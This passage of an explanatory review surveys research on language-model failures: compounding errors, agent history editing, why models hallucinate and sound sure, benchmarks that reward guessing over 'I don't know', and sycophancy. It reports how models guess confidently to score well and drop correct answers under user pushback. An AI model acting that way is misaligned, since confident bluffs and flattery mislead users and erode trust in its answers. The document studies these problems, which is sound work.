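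Larger models had the same weakness. With earlier mistakes in the context, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed an average of 37% worse on problems about geometric shapes and 36% worse on programming problems. Repeating even harmless text could make replies less varied. For one set of open-ended questions from real users, Gemini 2.5 Pro normally wrote about 49 different replies in 50 attempts. After a conversation that repeated one of its replies five times, it wrote only about eight different ones.

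It is very unusual for an assistant to answer the same question five times in identical words, and the most natural continuation of such a conversation is a sixth copy. These tests therefore partly measure how well a model continues a pattern, the same skill that lets it learn from examples in a prompt. Nam and colleagues found that training small models on invented histories containing errors made them much more resistant to such errors, but did not reliably make them better at correcting their own mistakes over several attempts.

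### Must errors compound?

Some researchers have concluded that long outputs from language models are bound to fail. The best-known version of the argument comes from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who in 2023 gave a talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model is one that builds on its own earlier output.) If each token is wrong with probability e, then the probability that n tokens contain no error is:

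P(no error) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 100 tokens has no errors 37% of the time, and a text of 500 tokens has none 0.7% of the time.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) points out that this objection applies to generating text from a model's own imperfect output, not to the chain rule, which can represent any distribution over texts. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) still treats it as an open question whether such errors must grow.

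The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they tend to cluster, which greatly changes the result. Suppose nine texts in ten have an error rate of 0.1% per token and the tenth has a rate of 9.1%. The average is still 1%, but about 55% of 500-token texts contain no error. Self-conditioning is one source of clustering, because it adds errors to a text only after the first one.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that tokens also differ in importance. They cite a study in which only about 9% of tokens depended strongly on distant context. Most of the rest follow from grammar or from what the text has already said. With k key tokens out of n, they propose:

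P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If 45 out of 500 tokens are key, each with an error rate of 1%, and the others are never wrong, the text is correct 64% of the time. But if key tokens always make up 9% of the text, the probability still falls exponentially with length, only more slowly, so this alone does not refute the argument. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore suppose that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the total or stops growing. They admit that nobody has yet measured the quantities in their formula together on one benchmark.

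The second assumption is that errors are permanent. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a formal version of the argument, which explicitly assumes that adding a token to each of two different texts can never bring them closer together. This is reasonable if the aim is to match a reference text token by token. But a model that writes "that can't be right" and redoes a calculation can still reach the correct answer. If a model makes an error on 1% of its tokens and later corrects nine out of ten of those errors, about 61% of its 500-token texts will end with no uncorrected errors.

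Even where both assumptions hold, the formula gives less reason for pessimism than it seems to. Sinha and colleagues turn it around to find the number of steps H that a model can complete with success rate s, if it gets each step right with probability p:

H = ln s / ln p

For a success rate of 50%, the task length H is 69 steps at 99% per-step accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and about 6,900 at 99.99%. An improvement that looks tiny on a test of single steps can therefore let a model do tasks ten times as long.

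Models can now do much longer tasks. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and measured the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. A model that never corrected itself would need an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps to match GPT-5's result, so a rate of 1% would be far too high.

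Adding numbers is much simpler than real work, and a long sum is easier than it looks because it can be split into parts. But the trend is similar for more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found in 2025 that the length of software tasks leading models could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling every seven months. Compounding mistakes do make long outputs less reliable, but how much less depends on the model and on whether it can correct itself.

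### Removing earlier output

If a model's own words mislead it, an obvious remedy is to delete them. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real conversations between people and chatbots. Four models, including GPT-5.2, answered the users' later messages both with the full history and with a shortened one, and GPT-5 judged which answer was better.

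Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary worked best, and often gave better answers than the full history. Keeping only the last exchange was often as good as keeping everything. Removing all the assistant's replies but keeping the user's messages made the answers somewhat worse, and removing the whole history made them much worse. Much of the history was unnecessary, since 36% of the users' later messages made sense on their own.

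Keeping the full history also caused some errors. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used a method called UMAP and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model carried over a UMAP setting, which caused a bug. Without its earlier reply in the history, it wrote correct code. A second model reviewed 729 replies by GPT-5.2 and found problems of this kind in 14% of them. Most often, GPT-5.2 had stuck to its earlier approach despite a new instruction.

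Huang and colleagues took 96 of these cases and replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. The problem disappeared in every case, so length alone did not cause it. The result is otherwise unsurprising, because the replies containing the mistakes had been removed.

Deleting the history is riskier when a model has done more than write. An agent, a model that uses software tools, may have sent an email or changed a database. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had entered a wrong value while filling in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan. The researchers stopped the agents at 319 such points, edited the record of what the agents had done, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They measured how many of the next few unfilled or wrong entries the models got right.

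With the original record, the models got 50% of these entries right. When the researchers added a note pointing out the error and giving the correct value, this rose to 66%. It fell to 44% when they instead rewrote the record to show the agent entering the correct value in the first place, but left the wrong value in the grid.

In a second experiment, the researchers stopped agents just after they had changed a database in a simulated set of everyday apps. They varied whether the database actually contained the change and whether the software's message reported success or failure. The table shows how often the two models then completed the whole task.

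| | Message reports success | Message reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change is missing | 28% | 45% |
| Change is present | 49% | 38% |

In both rows of the table, the models did better with the true message. A false report of failure could make them do the same thing twice. In tasks where the agent had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false report of failure and in 4% after a true report of success.

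The sizes of these effects warrant caution. The helpful note contained the answer, and most of the gain came from the one entry it named. The success and failure messages differed in wording as well as in whether they were true. Pakhomov and colleagues falsified records but did not test shortening or deleting them, which is what most real systems do.

Their results do fit the distinction between observing and producing. Ortega and colleagues concluded that an agent cannot learn about its task from its own actions, but can learn from their effects. A chatbot's wrong guess about a sum has no effects outside the conversation, so deleting it loses little. A message from a database is an observation, and an agent that loses it must check the database again or risk acting on false assumptions about the database.

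## Why do models state falsehoods, and why do they sound sure?

A model can also state a falsehood without an earlier mistake to build on. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe asking three chatbots in November 2025 what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Each gave a wrong answer instead of replying that it didn't know.

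Researchers call a plausible falsehood like this a hallucination. A model that reproduces the statistics of its training text will inevitably hallucinate sometimes, because the text omits many facts but rarely has a blank where a fact should be. The confident tone comes partly from the same text. Post-training can teach a model to admit ignorance, but most of the tests developers compete on reward guessing.

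### From writing to recognizing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025; revised in Nature, 2026) uses a statistical argument to show that writing only valid text is, in a sense, harder than recognizing whether text is valid. The proof uses the text generator as a classifier and shows that the classifier's mistakes set a minimum for the generator's errors.

We can divide a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E, which contain |V| and |E| texts respectively. The training text follows a distribution p, which we assume contains no errors. The trained model has its own distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the probability that a text it writes belongs to E.

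Now imagine a test. A coin flip decides whether the examiner draws a valid text from p or picks an error from E, with all errors equally likely, and the task is to say which it was. A language model can take this test without further training: it accepts a text as valid if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. Write err_iiv for the share of wrong verdicts ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Then:

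err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

If A is the set of texts above the threshold, δ is the absolute difference between how often the model writes texts from A, p̂(A), and how often they occur in the training distribution, p(A).

The argument for the formula starts with the errors that the classifier wrongly accepts. Each appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model writes it with probability above 1/|E|. So the model writes these errors at least twice as often as they cause wrong verdicts.

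The classifier's other mistake is to reject valid texts. Let B be the set of texts at or below the threshold. Training text falls into B with probability p(B), and half of the test comes from training text, so these mistakes make up p(B)/2 of the test. The probability that the model writes something in B is within δ of p(B). Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, since there are at most |V| of them and none has a probability above 1/|E|. The rest is errors, so the model writes an error in B with probability at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|. Adding the errors from A and B gives the formula.

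Suppose somebody asks for a person's birthday, and the training text never mentions it. The model has no basis for favoring any date, so it gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors. Every date's probability is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all and gets half of the test wrong. Because no date is above the threshold, δ is zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

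The term δ accounts for models that avoid errors by declining to answer. Suppose half of the documents that mention a person's birthday give the date, and the other half say that the writer doesn't know it. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors. But it gives that sentence a probability of 1, when its probability in the training distribution is 0.5, so δ is 0.5 and the formula no longer implies that the model must make errors.

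Pretraining pushes a model away from this solution. If the texts in A made up 60% of the training text but the model gave them only 50% of its probability, it could predict better by raising all their probabilities in proportion. A well-trained base model should therefore have a small δ, which is a weak form of calibration. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models like this. A program that answered questions from a database and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, but it would model human writing very poorly.

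### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues also estimate how many errors to expect on facts that follow no pattern. They build on Alan Turing's idea of using the share of observations that have occurred exactly once to estimate the probability that the next observation will be something new. If 20 of the 100 birds in a birdwatcher's notebook belong to species that appear there only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet in the notebook is about one in five.

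In the same way, if 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus are the only mention of that person's birthday, then about 20% of new birthday statements from the same source will be about people whose birthdays aren't in the corpus. A model that answers as often as human writers do has to give a date for these people, and it will nearly always be wrong, so its error rate will be at least about 20%. The birthdays mentioned once are used only to estimate how common the missing ones are. The model may have memorized them and still make these errors about other people.

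The exact statement assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others. If N is the number of training examples, sr is the share that appear once, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, then with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays with sr = 20% and δ = 0, the lower bound on the error rate is 18% with 100 million examples but 8% with one million, so "at least about 20%" is right only for large collections. A calibrated method exists whose error rate is at most roughly sr, so nobody could prove a lower bound much above sr under the same assumptions.

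The estimate agrees with some familiar observations. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, and every capital appears many times in the training text. In Fan and colleagues' newer benchmark of long conversations, models failed most often on niche knowledge, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*.

Invented references to books and articles, a notorious problem, fit this explanation less well, because most publications appear in many places, such as CVs and other papers' bibliographies. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause here is the network, which stores titles less reliably than a database would. Their main formula allows for this, because a badly built classifier makes mistakes even when the information was available. For example, an old-fashioned model that uses only the previous two words cannot determine whether "completely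 out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind". If the two are equally common, it will be wrong half the time, however much text it was trained on.

Counting letters is a more recent example. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. Models process such a word as a few tokens, for example D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found the single D. Reasoning can correct this kind of error, but it can't recover a birthday that was never in the training text.

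### What word-by-word prediction does not explain

The proof would apply equally to a system that composed an entire document in one step instead of one token at a time, provided that training had fitted it to the same distribution. Kalai and colleagues remark that people also produce one word at a time, and that statistically this matters no more for a model than for a speaker. Their Nature article emphasizes next-word prediction, but the theorem is the same.

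Conditioning therefore explains only part of hallucination. It explains the form of a false answer, since a question about a birthday makes a date the likely continuation, and a wrong date fits there as naturally as the right one. The answer is false because the model lacked the fact and had learned to answer about as often as people do. Further errors occur when the model builds on mistakes in its own earlier output.

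### Statements outside the training text

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, looked for the simplest property of a model that makes hallucination unavoidable. Using an earlier version of the theory, from Kalai and Vempala (2024), they settled on what they call innovation, the probability that a model gives to statements not in its training data.

Let U be the set of unseen statements, g(U) the model's innovation rate and g(H) its hallucination rate. Two assumptions carry the argument. There are at most K true statements altogether, and, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Each unseen statement then has at most a K/|U| chance of being true. For any ε between K/|U| and 1, the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − ε:

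g(H) ≥ g(U) × [1 − K/(ε × |U|)]

With 1,000 true statements, a million unseen ones and ε = 5%, the bracket is 0.98. If 30% of the model's output is new, at least 29.4% of its output is false.

This formula does not include calibration, so a model cannot escape the limit by being badly calibrated. It does not include the size of the training corpus either. Under the same assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's earlier limit no longer constrained models trained on very large corpora, which left some hope that enough text would end hallucination. According to Das and Srivastava, more text helps only if the model then says fewer new things.

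They also prove a limit that holds with a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|, which is 99.9% in this example:

g(H) ≥ g(U) / (K + 1)

If the model spreads its probability over many new statements, most of them are false, and if it puts it all on one, it has no basis for choosing which. This argument is neat but weak, because with 1,000 true statements it guarantees a hallucination rate of only about a thousandth of the innovation rate.

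Das and Srivastava's result depends mostly on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The sum 4,817 + 2,196 = 7,013 may well be absent from a training corpus, but a model that has learned to add has a basis for assigning 7,013 a higher probability than 7,014. The assumption rules out any such basis. The result is therefore persuasive for birthdays, but we can infer very little from it about arithmetic or anything else with a pattern that a model can learn.

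Das and Srivastava's experiment does not settle how far their result extends. They trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews to choose each word based on at most the previous six. They and four language models then judged whether the generated texts could be reviews. The share of texts that were new closely tracked the share judged not to be plausible reviews. But such simple models often write nonsense when they depart from their training text, and Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

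### Wrong answers when the right one was likely

A model sometimes gives a wrong answer when it had the right one available, so missing facts cannot explain every error. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) describes a question whose answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave 24% of the probability for the first token to "Saint", 12% to "St" and 13% to "C". These all begin accepted names for the building, which together had about 50%. But the software always took the most probable single token, which was "Mos" with 31%, so the model answered wrongly because the right answer's probability was split among several first tokens.

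To measure how common this is, the researchers gave about 3,000 short factual questions to each of nine post-trained Qwen and Llama models, with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each wrong answer, they added up the probabilities of all the first tokens that could begin an accepted answer. The total was at least 20% in 16% of the errors by the smallest models and in 47% of the errors by the largest Llama model.

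These figures probably overstate how often the models had learned the correct answer. In about four fifths of the cases, only the first token matched an accepted answer, as when a model wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The high probability of "Adam" may have come from "Levine" rather than "Smith", and Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate the two. The clearer cases, in which the first token was wrong, made up only 3 to 10% of all errors.

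The clearer cases show an effect of post-training. The average probability of the wrong first token rose from 31% in the smallest post-trained Qwen model to 57% in the largest, and from 33% to 49% in the post-trained Llama models. In base models it stayed near 30% at every size. So the larger post-trained models gave higher probability to the tokens they chose, including the wrong ones. Post-training may concentrate the probabilities much as a lower temperature does, as it seems to do when people prefer typical replies.

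Yeom and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Calderon and colleagues, who profiled what models know fact by fact and concluded that even frontier models fail to recall facts more often than they fail to store them.

### Familiar names

A model may also contain a signal that it lacks some information, but that signal may not change its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. According to *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, they found that the model declines by default, and that features for a known person or thing suppress this refusal.

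A mechanism like this could easily misfire. If a scientist's name appeared often in a model's training data but the title of her dissertation never did, the familiar name may still switch off the refusal. The model then has to write a title, and it can only produce a plausible one. Researchers suspect that many hallucinations arise this way.

Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in the small model Gemma 2 2B and changed them artificially. Some changes made the model produce made-up facts about names it had not learned about, and others made it refuse to answer questions about names it had. So these features help cause the refusal or the answer, at least in this small model.

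These features indicate that a subject is familiar, but a model can still be wrong about a familiar subject. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* describes Gemma, working in Arabic, confidently associating the Eiffel Tower with Dubai instead of Paris. Changing the features affected this false association just as it affected true ones.

### Why a guess sounds like a fact

People who don't know when a bridge opened seldom write about its opening. Most documents that discuss the date state it flatly, so a flat statement is the typical continuation of a question about it. Suppose a model assigns a total probability of 90% to replies that state an exact date, but no more than 2% to any one date. A random draw will usually produce a reply such as "The bridge opened on 4 May 1931", in the tone of an encyclopedia. The reply sounds sure because most of the probability is on replies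 that state a date, but the chance that this date is right is at best about 2%.

Normal writing has no convenient way to express such a low probability. Kalai and colleagues point out that it would be strange for a chatbot to reply "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th". A vaguer answer, such as "sometime in autumn", would be more natural and more often right, but bluffs tend to be specific.

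Asking a model the same question several times can reveal that it is guessing. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Each answer looked certain by itself, but they contradicted one another, and his birthday is in autumn. This method doesn't catch a popular misconception that the model has learned, because the model will repeat it every time.

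### Calibration before and after post-training

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that post-training made its calibration considerably worse. Yeom and colleagues cite a similar 2025 finding by Hu and colleagues, that post-training leaves models overconfident.

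Training that rewards correct answers can make a model more accurate while making its probabilities a worse guide to whether it is right. Suppose a calibrated model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If it samples its answer from these probabilities, it is right with probability 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34. If it always gives the first answer, it is right with probability 0.4. The training therefore pushes the probability of the first answer towards 1, although that answer is still right only 40% of the time.

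Some of the lost information remains elsewhere in the model. When Yeom and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin a correct answer, the total was within an average of 2 to 10 percentage points of the actual accuracy, even in post-trained models. But this calculation requires knowing the correct answer beforehand.

They also trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would answer a multiple-choice question correctly, using the model's activations before it had written anything. Given one question that a post-trained model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, the classifier rated the first as more likely to be right between 61 and 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model's activations can therefore contain information that its answer is likely to be wrong, even when the wording of the answer doesn't show it.

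A model's stated confidence has often been a poor guide to its accuracy. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, also measures how well models estimate their own accuracy. In mid-2025, most models had a calibration error above 70%, and no reported score on the questions exceeded 30%. But Kalai and colleagues warn against treating calibration error as a measure of hallucination, because a model that was always wrong and always gave its confidence as 0% would be perfectly calibrated.

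### When guessing pays

Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" whenever it is likely to be wrong. Whether this helps its test results depends on the scoring. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs k points and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the model's answer is right with probability p, its expected score is:

p − k × (1 − p)

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and "I don't know" scores 0. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). The threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1, 0.75 for 3 and 0.9 for 9. With no penalty it is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

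Most of the tests that matter to developers don't penalize wrong answers. Of the ten influential benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies, and its instructions suggest rating an admission of ignorance lower than a fair answer that contains some false statements.

They illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a collection of 4,326 short factual questions:

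| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

Ranking the models by accuracy would put o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini made almost four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini scored lower on the ordinary test because it declined to answer more often. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate (21.8% to 20.2%).

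These results show that the tests reward guessing, but not how much of the hallucination in current models is due to the tests. Measuring that would require training similar models under different scoring rules. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy here, so developers evidently care about more than leaderboards.

### Penalties the model can see

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. The rule might be that a wrong answer loses 3 points or, equivalently, that "I don't know" earns 75% of the credit. They want to add such rules to established benchmarks because separate tests for hallucination rarely appear on leaderboards.

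In February 2026, they tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answered each question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it said that it didn't know. The table shows the results with the ordinary questions, which mention no scoring rule. The figures for wrong answers were calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty, so rounding may put them off by a percentage point.

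| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard | No answer, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

Without the safeguard, Gemini 3 Pro almost never declined to answer, while Claude Opus 4.5 declined a third of the time. Claude was only moderately good at choosing which questions to decline, since it was still wrong on 45% of those it answered. The safeguard removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

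The questions are obscure. One gives the full name of the Mexican politician Santa Anna and asks in which years he was vice president. Error rates in ordinary use should be much lower, especially if the model can search the web, and companies have released newer models since. Still, three of the four leading models tested in early 2026 nearly always gave an answer when they lacked the correct one.

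The models adjusted to a stated penalty, but not enough. When the question said that a wrong answer would lose 1 point, Grok 4's score rose from 2 to 22 points out of 100, and GPT-5's from 5 to 18. When the models were told to make their best guess, Claude's accuracy rose from 37 to 46%. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to answer nothing. This is good evidence of overconfidence, because the models had been told exactly how sure they needed to be.

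With the rule stated, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. Kalai and colleagues present this as the main advantage of open rubrics, because a developer would no longer have to give up accuracy to reduce hallucinations. But the improvement at zero partly reflects the study's design. Declining to answer makes no sense without a penalty, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead.

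A more serious difficulty is that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure they want it to be. Kalai and colleagues concede that questions without such an instruction are more realistic. A model could learn to be careful when a prompt mentions a penalty and keep guessing confidently in normal conversation. The right level of caution also varies, since an invented weight limit for a lift could be dangerous but an invented acronym does little harm. The scoring also doesn't account for hedged answers such as "probably 1931, but check", which are often what a user needs.

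Web search reduces hallucinations but does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues note that a search sometimes finds nothing, and a test with no penalty for wrong answers still rewards guessing in those cases.

### What fluent errors do to readers

Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) suggests that chatbots may hallucinate less than before, but the remaining errors are harder to notice because chatbots state them in polished, very confident language. Two recent studies looked at how people react to such errors.

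Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. According to PCWPlus.hu's *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*, participants answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always say they didn't know. Some had access to answers from a chatbot that the researchers had chosen because it was nearly always wrong on such questions.

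HotNews.ro's *Chatboturile AI au un efect periculos, dar pe care nici nu-l realizăm* reports that 44% of people without the chatbot chose to say they didn't know, compared with only 3% of those with it. The people with the chatbot were a third as accurate as the others and about twice as confident. The drop in accuracy is hardly surprising, given the choice of chatbot, but the near disappearance of "I don't know" is striking. The researchers attribute it to how convincing the answers sound, but comparing people with and without a chatbot can't establish that, because hesitant answers might have had the same effect. The study is a preprint and hasn't yet been peer reviewed.

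Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar varied the conversational style of a chatbot that gave people false information, as McVerry (2026) describes in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you, but a simple habit can help you* adds that 477 people took part, and that one of the false claims was that ginger could work better than chemotherapy against cancer. For some participants, the chatbot made small talk, remembered details and typed its replies out gradually, while others got instant, impersonal answers. People trusted the friendlier version more, even when it was wrong. This is an effect of conversational manner, which is not quite the same as confident wording.

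The researchers also gave some participants a button for checking the chatbot's claims against evidence. Having the button made almost no difference to how much people trusted the chatbot. Those who used it trusted the chatbot much less afterwards, but only half of the people who had the button used it when doing so was optional.

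## Why do models take on the user's tone and opinions?

Chatbots tend to drift towards the style of the text they are answering, so a casual message gets a casual reply (stylistic convergence). They also tend to fit their replies to the user's mood, for example by comforting a sad user (emotional matching), and to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy (sycophancy). These behaviours have partly different causes. Text prediction can explain most of the stylistic convergence and some of the agreement. Post-training adds emotional validation and more agreement, though researchers dispute which stage of post-training matters most.

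### What conditioning predicts

Replies in human text tend to resemble the messages they answer, because people who write to each other often share a profession, a forum or a friendship. Slang in a message therefore makes slang more likely in the reply.

When a user expresses emotion, conditioning favours a reply that suits the user's mood but doesn't necessarily match it. News of a death usually brings condolences. An angry comment may bring an angry reply on a forum and a calm one from a customer service department.

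Claims are more complicated because they can be evidence. Suppose that people who write "I think the answer is B" on a four-option question are right 70% of the time, and otherwise pick each of the three wrong options equally often. They are seven times as likely to say B when B is correct as when A is. A model that assigned A seven times the probability of B should now assign them equal probabilities. An ideal reasoner would therefore switch to the user's answer if it had only slightly preferred another, but not if it had been nearly sure.

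Conditioning could also lead a model to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. If like-minded people mostly talk to each other, the typical reply to an opinion will agree with it. But people also reply to argue, so the effect depends on which kind of reply is more common in the training text.

### Copying style

In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had models take over one side of existing conversations. They used base and post-trained versions of eight Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The conversations came from film scripts, NPR radio interviews and a collection of everyday dialogues by learners of English. Each model read at least five turns and then wrote one speaker's lines from the sixth turn on.

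The researchers compared each reply with the other speaker's previous message. They measured how many names and other proper nouns the two had in common, and how many of the reply's words were new. For length and for nine categories of function words, such as pronouns and conjunctions, they used the formula:

similarity = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

Here a is the reply's value and b is the message's. An 8-word reply to a 12-word message scores 1 − 4/20 = 0.8.

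They also scored the line the original speaker wrote and a random line from another conversation in the same collection. For the 48 combinations of 16 models and three collections, the table shows how often the model's replies were significantly closer to the previous message than these lines were.

| Measure | Closer than random lines | Closer than the human lines |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 81% | 63% |
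| Shared words | 85% | 79% |
| Shared proper nouns | 100% | 35% |
| Function words | 92% | 10–56%, depending on the category |

The models usually adapted to the conversation, often more than people did. Base models generally copied more than post-trained ones, except that post-trained models repeated more proper nouns than either base models or people. Blevins and colleagues suggest that post-training encourages models to introduce new information, which would make their replies less similar in other respects.

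A model can match a user's function words without adapting to them. Most messages contain no quantifiers, such as "some", so a model that rarely uses quantifiers will match most messages. This may explain why base models seemed to match quantifiers more closely than people did. The largest Llama base model used fewer quantifiers than people, by about the same amount whether or not the previous message contained one. Post-trained models, by contrast, used conjunctions too often to match the user.

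People adjust their speech to each other partly for social reasons. Blevins and colleagues think models do it because they learned from complete documents, often by a single author, whose style stays the same throughout. Their study also suggests that models do more than echo the latest message. On most measures, a model's first line was more like the earlier lines of the speaker it was replacing than those of the other speaker, as a person's line would be.

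None of the conversations involved a real chatbot user, and the software stopped each reply at 40 tokens. Turns in the radio interviews averaged about 48 words, so the limit probably affected the length comparison for those interviews.

### A user's claim as evidence

Researchers have disputed the origin of sycophancy for several years. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the history. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large base models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that training on human preferences neither increased nor removed this. In 2023, the writer nostalgebraist reran part of the test on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. The same year, Sharma and colleagues traced the behaviour to preference training, because the models that predict people's judgments favoured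 replies that agreed with the user.

Yao and colleagues suspected that counting changed answers had confused the matter, since a model changes its answer only if a claim outweighs its confidence in that answer. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including base models and their post-trained descendants. Each question appeared once alone and once after a line such as "I think the answer is B". From the probabilities of the option letters, they calculated two quantities:

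gap = log p(model's own answer) − log p(named answer)

push = gap without the claim − gap with the claim

The gap is the lead of the model's own answer, and the push is how much of that lead the claim removes. For an ideal reasoner, Bayes' rule gives:

push = log [ p(claim | named answer is correct) / p(claim | own answer is correct) ]

In the earlier example, this is ln 7, or about 1.9. It depends on the speaker's reliability, not on the probability the model had assigned to its answer.

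The models partly fitted this pattern. On questions a model answered correctly by itself, the push from a wrong suggestion varied by at most a factor of two or three between the model's least and most firmly held answers, while the gap varied much more. Base models also gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is almost always wrong. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons, each between two sources or wordings, on four datasets. Released models ranked the two in the same order as their base models in 196 of 200 cases.

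However, much of the shift toward the named option was unrelated to evidence. The line "One of the listed options is B" gives no information about which answer is correct, but it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement. The unreliable stranger also made the named option more likely in every model. If such a stranger is right only 4% of the time and spreads the errors evenly, an ideal reasoner would lower the odds of the named option relative to each of the others by a factor of eight. A user who insisted on an answer also moved the models more than a professor who stated or insisted on it.

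Post-training made the models much surer of their answers, multiplying the top answer's lead over the second choice by between two and twenty. Released models therefore changed their answers less often than base models when the claim came with the question, even though the claim shifted them at least as much. In three of the five model families, post-training increased the influence of a claim attributed to a professor or the user from roughly one log unit above a bare mention to between two and four. One log unit multiplies the odds by 2.7, and four multiply them by 55. A test that only counted changed answers could miss this increase.

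### Objections after an answer

Models behaved differently when the user objected to an answer they had already given. Yao and colleagues replied to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which offers no argument or alternative answer. Base models mostly kept their answers, including almost all of the fifth they held most firmly. Released models gave up more than half of the answers they held most loosely and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly.

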